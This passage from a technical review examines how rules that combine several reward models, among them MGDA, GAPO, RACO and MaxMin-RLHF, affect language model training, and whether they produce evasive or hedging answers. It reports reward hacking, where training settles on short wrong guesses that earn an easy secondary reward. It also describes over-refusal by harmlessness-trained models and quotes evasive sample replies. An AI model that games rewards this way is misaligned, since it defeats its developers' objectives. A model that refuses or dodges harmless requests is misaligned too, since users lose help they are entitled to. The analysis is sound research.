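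The weights made little difference with the first base model but a large difference with the second. Both single-score models scored refusals higher than answers for most of the safe requests, so training on either one could produce an overcautious policy without combining any rewards.

### When the easier reward takes over

The rules so far differ in how they treat low scores. Another problem arises when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. The proof by Li and colleagues in *Multi-Reward Hacking* concerns a choice between two kinds of attempt. An easy attempt always earns the secondary reward, such as brevity, and earns the main reward, such as correctness, with probability $\eta$. A serious attempt earns both with probability $\eta$ and otherwise earns the main reward alone with probability $\rho$. For a rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the easy attempt's expected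 advantage is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big].$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and one success is rewarded more than none. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, a serious attempt is correct 91% of the time and an easy one 10%, yet the average of the two rewards is still 0.045 higher for the easy attempt. The proof shows that training in this simplified setting always ends with the easy attempt, whatever the initial policy. A log-sigmoid sum with the same reference for both rewards also meets the conditions, because it still rewards a single success. The researchers did not test that rule.

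They did test several others on mathematics problems. In one setting the secondary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens, and in the other it was for answering with a negative number, which was correct only about 5% of the time. The table gives the share of problems solved within four attempts.

| Rule | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative, 1.7B model | Negative, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
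| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal-weight sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Per-answer minimum | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Constraint with adjustable weight | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Correctness gate | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

Putting the two rewards on a common scale before adding them did no better than the equal-weight sum. A small weight on the secondary reward protected correctness in only one of the four cases.

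The minimum also encouraged short wrong guesses, contrary to what the opening section suggested. In the brevity runs, answers averaged nine tokens under both the minimum and the sum. Under the minimum, a correct solution of more than 200 tokens gets no reward, while a short guess gets the full reward if it is right, which happened about one time in eight for the smaller model. These answers had almost no content, but they weren't evasive, since each gave a definite number.

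Li and colleagues' correctness gate gives a wrong answer 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. To choose the main reward, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the policy towards strange new behaviour. This test selected correctness in every setting they tried. In the brevity runs, the gate shortened answers by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

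The gate would discourage middle answers too. In the three-answer example, with safety as the main reward, the same formula gives refusal 0.5, compliance 0 and the middle answer $a(1+a)/2$, so the middle answer wins only if $a$ is above about 0.62. With helpfulness as the main reward, the threshold is the same, but below it compliance wins instead of refusal, even for a dangerous request. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes a single main goal, and a developer who wants both helpfulness and safety may not have one.

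## Min-norm and conflict-averse gradient methods

The rules covered so far combine the scores and then train on the result. Gradient methods instead compute a separate gradient for each reward model, which is the direction in which a small change to the language model's parameters would raise that reward model's average score fastest. They then choose a training step that suits all the gradients. Because they work with average scores, as a worst-off-group objective does, they should treat noncommittal answers differently than a per-answer minimum does.

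### The shortest combination of gradients

The basic method is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied it to language models. If $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are the gradients of $m$ objectives, MGDA considers all their weighted averages and picks the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

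The result, $d$, is the min-norm gradient. A small step of size $\eta$ along $d$ raises objective $i$ by about $\eta\,g_i\cdot d$, so the dot products show which objectives improve.

Since $d$ is the shortest weighted average, mixing in a little more of any $g_i$ can't shorten it. Moving from $d$ to $d+t(g_i-d)$ for a small positive $t$ changes the squared length by about $2t\,d\cdot(g_i-d)$. That change can't be negative, so

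$$g_i\cdot d\;\ge\;\|d\|^2.$$

Every objective therefore improves unless $d$ is zero. If $g_i$ already has a positive weight in $d$, mixing in a little less of it can't shorten $d$ either, so the two sides must be equal. All the objectives with positive weight improve at the same rate, $\|d\|^2$.

The smallest gradient has the most influence on the step. Each gradient is itself one of the weighted averages, so $d$ is never longer than the shortest gradient. Suppose two perpendicular gradients have lengths of 1 and 0.1. MGDA gives them weights of about 0.01 and 0.99, and each objective gains about 0.0099 per unit of step size. Equal weights would give gains of 0.5 and 0.005. Part of this difference arises because MGDA's step is about five times shorter. If both steps had the same length, MGDA would give the second objective ten times the gain it gets from equal weights, and the first objective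 a tenth.

The scale of the scores still matters, but in the opposite way from a weighted sum. Multiplying every helpfulness score by 10 makes the helpfulness gradient ten times longer, which gives helpfulness more influence in a sum and less in MGDA. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gradient of the average, so the arbitrary zero points that can decide the result under a per-answer minimum don't affect it here.

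### A step away from the middle answer

In the three-answer example, suppose again that the middle answer scores $a=0.4$ and that each answer starts with probability one third. The model has three parameters, one per answer, which it converts into probabilities. The gradient's entry for an answer with probability $p$ and score $r$ is $p(r-\bar{r})$, where $\bar{r}$ is the current average score.

| Training signal | Compliance | Refusal | Middle answer |
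|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient | 0.178 | −0.156 | −0.022 |
| Safety gradient | −0.156 | 0.178 | −0.022 |
| Min-norm step | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.022 |
| Equal-weight step | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.022 |
| Step under the per-answer minimum | −0.044 | −0.044 | 0.089 |

The helpfulness and safety gradients have the same length, so MGDA weights them equally and takes the same step as the equal-weight sum. That step makes the middle answer less likely, while the per-answer minimum makes it more likely.

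This holds for any starting probabilities, not just equal ones, and for any scale of the scores. As with the minimum of averages, giving the middle answer more often lowers the total of the two average scores when $a$ is below 0.5. A step that raises both averages raises that total, so any method that improves both objectives at every step must make the middle answer less likely. The middle answer can become more likely only if $a$ is above 0.5, the same threshold as under the equal-weight sum.

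The starting model affects where training ends. The earlier starting model complies 80% of the time, refuses 15% and gives the middle answer 5%, with an average helpfulness of 0.82 and an average safety of 0.17. Under MGDA, both averages rise at the same rate until the model stops giving the middle answer, at which point it complies 82.5% of the time and refuses 17.5%. Training on a weighted sum with slightly more weight on helpfulness would instead continue until the model always complied.

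Adding a KL penalty to both objectives doesn't help the middle answer either. In this example, MGDA can then stop only at a policy that maximizes some weighted sum of the two penalized objectives. For $\beta=0.2$ and equal starting probabilities, these policies give the middle answer at most 23% of the time, and they reach that maximum when the weights are equal.

### Where the training stops

MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero. The model is then at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every objective at once. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but some Pareto-stationary policies aren't Pareto-optimal, so MGDA can stop at a policy that is worse than another on every objective.

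A model can reach such a point when just one gradient is zero. If earlier safety training has raised a model's safety score as far as small steps can take it, the safety gradient is zero and the model is Pareto-stationary, however unhelpful it is. MGDA would then stop updating the model, while a weighted sum would continue to improve helpfulness.

Training can also slow down before it reaches that point. If the helpfulness and safety gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 0.001, MGDA improves each objective by about one millionth per unit of step size, whereas equal weights would improve helpfulness by 0.5. Optimisers such as Adam partly compensate by rescaling short steps, but the direction would still mostly follow the safety gradient.

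The predicted fault of a min-norm method is therefore that it stops early and leaves the language model too close to where it started. The model would keep its existing habits, whether those are answering directly or hedging and refusing harmless requests. An experiment could test this by starting with one direct model and one evasive model and training each with the same reward models, once under MGDA and once under a weighted sum. If the prediction is right, the evasive model will stay more evasive under MGDA than under the weighted sum, and the direct model will not become evasive under either.

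### Rescaled gradients in practice

Li and colleagues criticize MGDA for improving objectives equally and following the smallest gradient, because a well-trained objective can slow progress on one that is not. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before finding the shortest average. Each objective's gain is then proportional to its original gradient's length to the power $p$. In the perpendicular example, the gains are 0.5 and 0.05 at $p=1$, and 0.99 and 0.0099 at $p=2$.

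With only two objectives, this rescaling removes most of the difference between GAPO and a weighted sum. At $p=1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1, and the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint, so GAPO averages the two rescaled gradients equally. At $p=2$, if the gradients are perpendicular, GAPO's step has the same direction as the equal-weight sum of the original gradients.

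Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the helpfulness and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. Storing full gradients for several objectives takes too much memory, so they computed each objective's weight from the last layer's gradients alone. As a result, the guarantee that every objective improves doesn't strictly apply to the whole model. The table gives average scores from the same two reward models on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

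| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Answers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Sum with adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

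Plain MGDA gained 5.0 points on helpfulness and 4.2 on harmlessness, so it didn't stall near the starting model. These gains are roughly equal, as the theory predicts. The model trained only on harmlessness refuses most prompts and scores −7.21 on helpfulness, far below MGDA's 7.34, so MGDA didn't teach the model to refuse everything. The closest comparison with a weighted sum is the method that starts with equal weights and adjusts them during training, and its scores are almost the same as MGDA's.

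These scores are good evidence against widespread refusal but weaker evidence against blandness, because reward models often rate vague answers as highly as specific ones. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the answers. They told it to consider, when scoring harmlessness, whether the assistant "skillfully avoids or neutrally handles" political controversies. Following these instructions may lead it to score evasive answers highly, whichever rule was used to train the model.

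In one of two printed examples comparing the models' replies, a user asked for the area of a 20-sided die. The harmlessness-only model gave a wrong formula and asked for the side length, and the Safe RLHF model gave a formula but no number. The MGDA model confidently answered 5 square centimetres for sides of 1 centimetre, though the correct figure is about 8.7. GAPO with $p=1$ used the right formula but multiplied wrongly and got 43.3 square inches for sides of 1 inch. Neither the MGDA nor the GAPO reply contains a hedge, though a hedge would have improved both.

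The other user wanted a subtle joke about someone's appearance. The MGDA model wrote that it was not one to make fun of people, then praised the person's "particular sense of style" and called their clothes a conversation starter. This could be a polite deflection or the veiled insult the user requested. GAPO with $p=1$ declined and suggested giving compliments. The reply printed for $p=2$ matches the starting model's long refusal word for word. This is more likely to be a copying error than a real result, because the models' outputs are partly random.

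### A shortcut that judges each answer

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) estimates that computing the full min-norm step for ten objectives and ten billion parameters would take about a trillion operations. Its method, PAMA, avoids this computation by working with advantages, which measure how far an answer scores above or below the model's current average. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then finds the weighted average of the resulting values that is closest to zero. The training signal is therefore the smallest advantage if every reward model gives the answer a positive one, and zero otherwise.

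This turns a gradient method back into something close to a per-answer minimum, except that an answer must score above the model's current average on every objective. In the three-answer example with $a=0.4$ and equal starting probabilities, no answer does, because compliance is below average on safety, refusal is below average on helpfulness, and the middle answer is slightly below average on both. With exact advantages, training would stop immediately, even though dropping the middle answer would raise both averages. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but this example suggests that the proof doesn't apply when the rule handles each answer separately.

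PAMA can favour the middle answer if the starting model is poor. Suppose half of the model's answers are gibberish that both reward models score 0, and the rest are split equally among compliance, refusal and the middle answer. Average helpfulness and average safety are then both about 0.23. The middle answer is above average on both, at 0.4, while compliance and refusal are each above average on only one, so the first update would reinforce only the middle answer. If the model also gave a good answer that both reward models scored at 0.8, PAMA would reinforce that answer more strongly.

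The experiments by He and Maghsudi can't settle whether this happens in practice. They trained models to write long and positive film reviews, long and humorous replies, and long and harmless replies. PAMA achieved higher rewards than a fixed weighted sum on most measures. An approximate version of MGDA was unstable, and both its rewards fell in the humour experiment. All three tasks rewarded length, which discourages a one-line evasion but not a long, vague answer. He and Maghsudi did not measure hedging or refusal, and they trained the two larger models with only one random seed.

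### Staying close to the weighted sum

Chen and colleagues describe MGDA as often too conservative, and note that it may stop at a compromise unrelated to the weights a developer wants. They build instead on conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad, a method from 2021. CAGrad starts from the weighted gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the step whose smallest gain is as large as possible:

$$\max_d\;\min_i\;g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

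The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the step may depart from the weighted sum. At $c=0$ the step equals that sum. In the perpendicular example with equal weights and $c=0.4$, CAGrad's gains are 0.5 for the first objective and 0.025 for the second. The first gain is the same as under the equal-weight sum, and the second is five times as large. In the three-answer example, CAGrad moves in the same direction as the equal-weight sum, away from the middle answer, but takes a longer step.

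CAGrad's correction can override the developer's weights. Chen and colleagues construct a problem where two objectives conflict completely and have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The correction puts 69% of its weight on the minor objective and points partly against the weighted gradient. Their version, RACO, therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at its assigned weight. After 100 steps, the minor objective's loss had risen from 1.41 to 2.87 under the weighted sum, 2.19 under RACO and 1.77 under the original CAGrad. Both conflict-averse methods limited the rise but didn't prevent it, so a conflict-averse step doesn't guarantee that every objective improves.

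Chen and colleagues also prove that any point to which RACO converges is both Pareto-stationary and a critical point of the weighted loss, where the weighted gradient is zero. RACO therefore adds no new stopping points where an evasive model could get stuck. In the three-answer example with a KL penalty, the weighted objective has only one optimum, so RACO would end with the same 23% share for the middle answer as the equal-weight sum. A real language model's loss has many critical points, and the two methods could reach different ones or differ because training stops before they converge. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while training estimates them from small batches.

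The RACO experiments come close to changing only the aggregation rule. One baseline, DPO Loss Weight, trains on the same comparisons but adds the gradients with fixed weights, and the researchers describe it as RACO without the conflict handling. Both methods use direct preference optimisation, and reward models were used only after training, to score the policies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

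At high harmlessness weights, RACO scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the weighted baselines and much higher on helpfulness. The opposite result would be more likely if conflict-averse steps taught models to refuse or say little. A GPT-5.1 judge told to put harmlessness first was less favourable to RACO in some of these cases. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO's win rate against one baseline on a Qwen base model was only 43%. The researchers chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, and did not match how far each method moved the policy from its starting point. They also did not count hedges, evasions or refusals.

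The printed replies give mixed evidence. In one example, which uses a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a user asked for slang terms for adult films. The weighted-sum model listed some terms but surrounded them with warnings and repeatedly discouraged the user from discussing the subject. The RACO model also gave long caveats, declined several times to provide a glossary, and discussed how film critics use terms such as "mise-en-scène". Chen and colleagues consider the RACO reply safer and still informative. However, it is more evasive than the weighted-sum reply, and the request was arguably harmless.

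When another user planned to damage the brakes on someone's bicycle, the weighted-sum model was this time vaguer than the RACO model. It called the plan inadvisable, then suggested that the other person might be new to bicycle maintenance. The RACO model began "Don't do that!", said that breaking someone's property is illegal and suggested talking to the person or telling an adult. In other examples, changing the weights within RACO changed how it refused. When a user asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 gave a one-line refusal, while the model with equal weights declined but offered to write a romantic scene.

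### Letting one objective lose for a while

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue something close to the suspicion about evasive answers. They say that rigid rules leave a model in a "risk-averse equilibrium", a cautious compromise that it could escape if one objective were allowed to get worse temporarily. They count both the weighted sum and MGDA as rigid rules, so their argument doesn't single out conflict-averse methods.

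Their definition starts from what the other objectives could gain at the expense of objective $k$. If $J_j$ is the average reward for objective $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, this surplus is

$$S^{-k}(\pi)=\max_{\|d\|\le 1}\;\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\,\nabla J_j(\pi)\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \nabla J_k(\pi)\cdot d<0.$$

A policy is in a risk-averse equilibrium if its weighted gradient is zero but the surplus for at least one objective exceeds a small threshold.

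This definition includes good compromises as well as bad ones. When the weighted gradient is zero, the other objectives' combined gradient cancels objective $k$'s. The surplus then equals $w_k\|\nabla J_k\|$, which is positive whenever objective $k$ could still improve by itself, as it could at almost any balance between conflicting objectives. In the three-answer example with a KL penalty, even the best policy under equal weights would count as risk-averse if the threshold were small enough, because more compliance would still raise helpfulness.

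The proof that Tan and colleagues' method escapes such an equilibrium also assumes that the weighted total curves upwards in the direction the other objectives prefer. A very small step from the equilibrium leaves the total unchanged, so whether a larger step helps depends on this curvature. But they describe the trap as a local peak, where the total curves downwards, so the assumption fails there.

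The method itself, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces an objective's objection to an answer when the others benefit enough. Let $A_k$ be the answer's advantage for objective $k$, and let $S_k$ be a weighted sum of its advantages for the other objectives, which serves as a cheap estimate of the surplus. The method multiplies $A_k$ by a "lenient mask":

$$m_k=\begin{cases}2\,\sigma(-S_k/\tau) & \text{if } A_k<0 \text{ and } S_k\ge 0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

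The mask is 1 when the other objectives gain nothing, so the objection counts in full. It falls towards 0 as their gain grows, at a rate set by the temperature $\tau$.

The mask works against the middle answer, which is nearly the opposite of what a disagreement penalty does. With equal weights, equal starting probabilities, $a=0.4$ and $\tau=0.5$, compliance is 0.53 above average for helpfulness and 0.47 below average for safety. The mask roughly halves the safety penalty, which raises compliance's combined advantage from 0.03 to 0.15. Refusal gets the same increase. The middle answer is below average on both objectives, so its advantage stays at −0.07. For the first update, the score the middle answer needs to come out ahead rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. The method discourages empty compromises, but partly by reducing the safety penalty on a dangerous answer. With two objectives, the "coalition"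 that outweighs safety consists only of the helpfulness model.

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 score the answers from 0 to 10.

| Training | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| Labelled "helpfulness only" | 3.57 | 8.71 |
| Labelled "harmlessness only" | 5.79 | 8.47 |

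The labels for the two single-objective models appear to be swapped. The model labelled as trained only for helpfulness has the lower helpfulness score of the two, and scores from separate reward models show the same reversal. If the labels are swapped, the model trained with the lenient method was almost as helpful as the one trained only for helpfulness, and more harmless than either single-objective model.

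These scores capture over-refusal better than most. The judge's instructions cap the helpfulness score at 2 for refusing a legitimate question, and the harmlessness score at 8 for wrongly rejecting a safe one or lecturing the user. An average of 9.28 therefore suggests that over-refusal was infrequent. The judge penalizes blandness less, since an accurate but generic answer can still get 6 to 8 for helpfulness. When the researchers removed the mask, which turns their method into roughly a weighted sum, training levelled off at a lower reward. That comparison changes little besides the combination rule, but it measures reward, not evasiveness.

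Some of the sample replies are evasive, including a few from the lenient method. One user asked how to quieten annoying children on a flight. The lenient model advised the user to be more considerate, patient and positive, but suggested nothing specific to do about the children. GAPO's reply was a general remark about what parents, passengers and crew should do. The model trained only for helpfulness suggested asking a flight attendant.

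In another set of examples, a user asked whether flight attendants need special training. With a weight of 0.7 on one objective, the lenient model mentioned 12 weeks of training, a written exam and a flight test. At 0.9, it replied that it did not understand the question. The paper describes 0.9 as the highest weight on helpfulness, but the reply looks more like the result of a harmlessness reward, so these labels may be swapped too. When a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the model labelled as trained for harmlessness alone answered "What do you mean?", although it was trained on only one reward.

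## Serving the worst-off group, and writing for consensus

Reward models can also represent groups of people who want different things from the same language model, and some conflict-averse rules then protect the group that fares worst. Whether this leads to empty answers depends partly on what kind of text suits everyone. The best evidence comes from two large experiments in which people with opposing views rated statements written for their whole group.

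### Why one reward model fails a minority

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B just as strongly. In the pooled comparisons, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A single reward model would score A about 1 point above B, while one trained only on the minority's comparisons would score B 2.2 points above A. More data from the same people wouldn't help, because the single model already matches the pooled preferences exactly.

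Chakraborty and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the comparisons, the parameters of the single reward model differ from those that would suit the group by at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose the most.

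To test this, they had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than guessing for the minority.

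MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group without data on who belongs to which group. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each person to the one under which their recorded choices are most probable. It then retrains each reward model on the comparisons made by the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Ten choices can be enough to place someone. If one reward model gives each choice a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4, all ten choices together are about 270 times as probable under the first. In a test with 60 simulated people in two equal groups, the method had placed everyone correctly after four rounds. But the developer chooses the number of groups, so a group's reward model can still average out the preferences of a minority within it.

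### From the average to the worst-off group

Economists call the functions in Xiong and Singh's family of rules "welfare functions" and use them to combine the interests of several people. The geometric mean ($p=0$) lies between the average ($p=1$) and the minimum ($p=-\infty$). For two groups, it is the square root of the product of their rewards.

Suppose one policy gives two groups average rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives both groups 0.55. The first policy has the higher average across groups (0.6 against 0.55), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.55 against 0.52) and the higher minimum (0.55 against 0.3).

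The choice of $p$ affects the middle answer only if the developer applies the formula to each answer separately. In the three-answer example, this gives compliance and refusal a score of $0.5^{1/p}$ each when $p$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the score $a$ that the middle answer must exceed to win.

| Exponent | Applied to each answer | Applied to average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
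| $p=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $p=0$, geometric mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| $p=-\infty$, minimum | 0 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column never changes, because an equal mix of compliance and refusal still gives both groups 0.5. In the middle column, the geometric mean already favours an almost worthless answer as much as the minimum does.

In Xiong and Singh's comparison at the minimum end of the scale, their method achieved a higher minimum reward than MaxMin-RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135), but a slightly lower one for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146).

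### Compromise, alternation or less content

Neither team analysed the wording of the answers, but the measures they report give some clues about hedging. Xiong and Singh report rewards, while Chakraborty and colleagues report sentiment, length and win rates.

In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so neither group had to give anything up. However, length alone can't distinguish a concise review from an empty one.

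The larger experiment used groups with opposing tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to those of its starting model, Tulu2-7B.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
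| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

If GPT-4 had judged only how difficult an answer was, every win with one group would have been a loss with the other, and the two win rates would add up to 100%. This would be true whether the model wrote at a medium level or alternated between simple and advanced answers. The rates in the last column add up to almost exactly 100%. For MaxMin-RLHF they add up to between 110% and 118%, so some answers probably improved in ways that both groups liked. The model may instead have seen each group's instruction when it answered and written differently for each, but the paper is unclear on this.

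The group that wanted "very informative" answers preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model 56% of the time, which is mild evidence that the method doesn't make answers bland. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The theoretical algorithm in Xiong and Singh's paper returns an equal mixture of the policies from every round, each of which maximises a different weighted sum of the objectives. A user could therefore get an answer that favours one objective today and a different objective tomorrow. The practical version averages the weights instead and produces a single policy for one weighted sum.

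### Statements that opponents can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write text that people with opposing views would accept. Across training and testing, they recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, turned each group's opinions into 16 candidate consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions to select one.

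Participants rated the selected statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and quality. On 40.8% of the questions that had divided a group, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Without the selection step, the figure was 31.9%. In another test, participants preferred the best of three model statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time.

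To check whether people agreed with the model's statements because the statements were generic, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some participants' opinions out of the model's input. Those participants' agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of participants whose opinions were included, while their quality ratings were about the same. Generic statements should have pleased both groups equally, so these must have had some content specific to the opinions behind them.

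The printed examples also take positions. One group discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, which three members opposed and one supported. Three versions of the model wrote different statements:

| Statement | Ratings from the three opponents | Rating from the supporter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not in the home | 5, 7, 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Ban it in the home if children are present | 4, 6, 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
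| Ban it in the home | 2, 3, 3 | 6 | 3.5 |

The second statement is the most obvious compromise, but the supporter liked it even less than the first. The first statement has both the highest average and the highest minimum, so either rule would select it.

In another example, the model's statement was one-sided rather than bland. Five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. The statement copied one supporter's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about not giving "a handout to the idle", and left out the view of the member who opposed subsidies. The emptiest statement, which supported subsidies "in so far as it is seen to be in the national interest", came from a much smaller model that was only prompted with examples.

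The experiment guarded against empty text by training the model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. The instructions defined a high-quality statement as clear, coherent and able to justify its position. A developer who trained only on agreement might get vaguer statements.

### Changing only the welfare function

Bakker and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one needed to test the hypothesis. They kept the language model and reward model fixed and selected statements by the average, product or minimum of the predicted agreement scores. They applied the rule to each statement separately, so the minimum is a per-answer minimum.

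The choice of rule did not reliably change participants' average agreement or the agreement of the person who agreed least. In the only statistically significant comparison, selecting by the average produced higher agreement from that person than selecting by the minimum, the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers suggest that selecting by the average already raises the agreement of the least satisfied member, so the rules tend to favour similar statements.

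Another cause may be that each person's scores have an arbitrary zero point. The reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its training didn't put different people's scores on a common scale. As a result, one participant's scores could determine every minimum.

This result is some evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't settle the question. The researchers measured agreement and quality, not specificity or hedging. They also varied the rule only for choosing among 16 finished statements. A rule can't select an empty statement if all 16 have content, but reinforcement learning could gradually make empty statements more common. An easy first check would be to count the concrete proposals in the statements each rule selected.

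### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this system into the Habermas Machine. It converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the statements and uses the rankings in a simulated election. Rankings don't depend on the zero point or scale of anyone's scores. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes a revised version. The study had 5,734 participants and did not compare welfare functions.

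In one experiment, 75 groups each had a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who received some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

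These ratings are good evidence that the statements weren't empty, because they come from people rather than from a reward model that may overrate vague text. But they show only that the statements were more informative than those of amateur mediators, who faced the same pressure to please everyone.

Tessler and colleagues also used a program that converts text into numbers to measure where each statement stood between "agree" and "disagree". About 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. This suggests the system doesn't simply side with the majority. But the measure can't distinguish between a detailed compromise, a survey of both sides and a vague remark, since all three could fall in the middle of the scale.

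The discussions also changed people's minds and left groups less divided. On each question, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average. It didn't change when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. Entirely empty statements would be unlikely to shift opinions in this way.

Larger groups may be harder to satisfy with a specific statement. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that seeking endorsement from a large group could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". If each person independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all five members of a small group would accept it 77% of the time, but all 100 members of a larger group would do so less than 1% of the time. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would therefore put more pressure on the model to drop the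 proposal as the group grew, while a rule that maximizes average satisfaction would not, since about 95% of people would still accept it.

The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the results in two more rounds. This would make the process easier to check, but specific proposals would have to survive all three rounds, and nobody seems to have tested how many would.

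### When several views are a fair answer

Researchers disagree about whether presenting several views is a fair answer or a way of avoiding one. Tessler and colleagues argue that a group statement can include several views. People may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every opinion in it. Whether to lower the voting age to 16, for example, depends partly on values, so a clear account of each side's reasons can be more useful than a verdict.

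The 2026 study *Jagged Judges*, by contrast, counts opposing arguments as hedging when they qualify the model's position, so the same paragraph could count as fair representation in one study and hedging in another. A rise in "hedging" after a change of aggregation rule would mean little unless the researchers separated accounts of real disagreement from expressions of doubt. Tests of political even-handedness, covered in the next section, face the same classification problem.

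Whether hedging is justified depends largely on whether the disagreement is about values or facts. For example, whether a lower speed limit is worth the longer journeys is partly a question of values, but whether it would save fuel is a question of fact. The Habermas Machine is designed to treat participants fairly, but it doesn't check facts, and its developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. A chatbot that gave a false claim equal space to please the people who believe it would be hedging without good reason.

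The reader's purpose matters too. In both experiments, the readers had written the opinions themselves and were looking for common ground. A chatbot user usually isn't negotiating with the groups whose preferences trained the model. If the user asks for the strongest case for lowering the voting age, a balanced survey doesn't answer the question. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could misrepresent the people who disagreed by presenting a consensus statement as unanimous.

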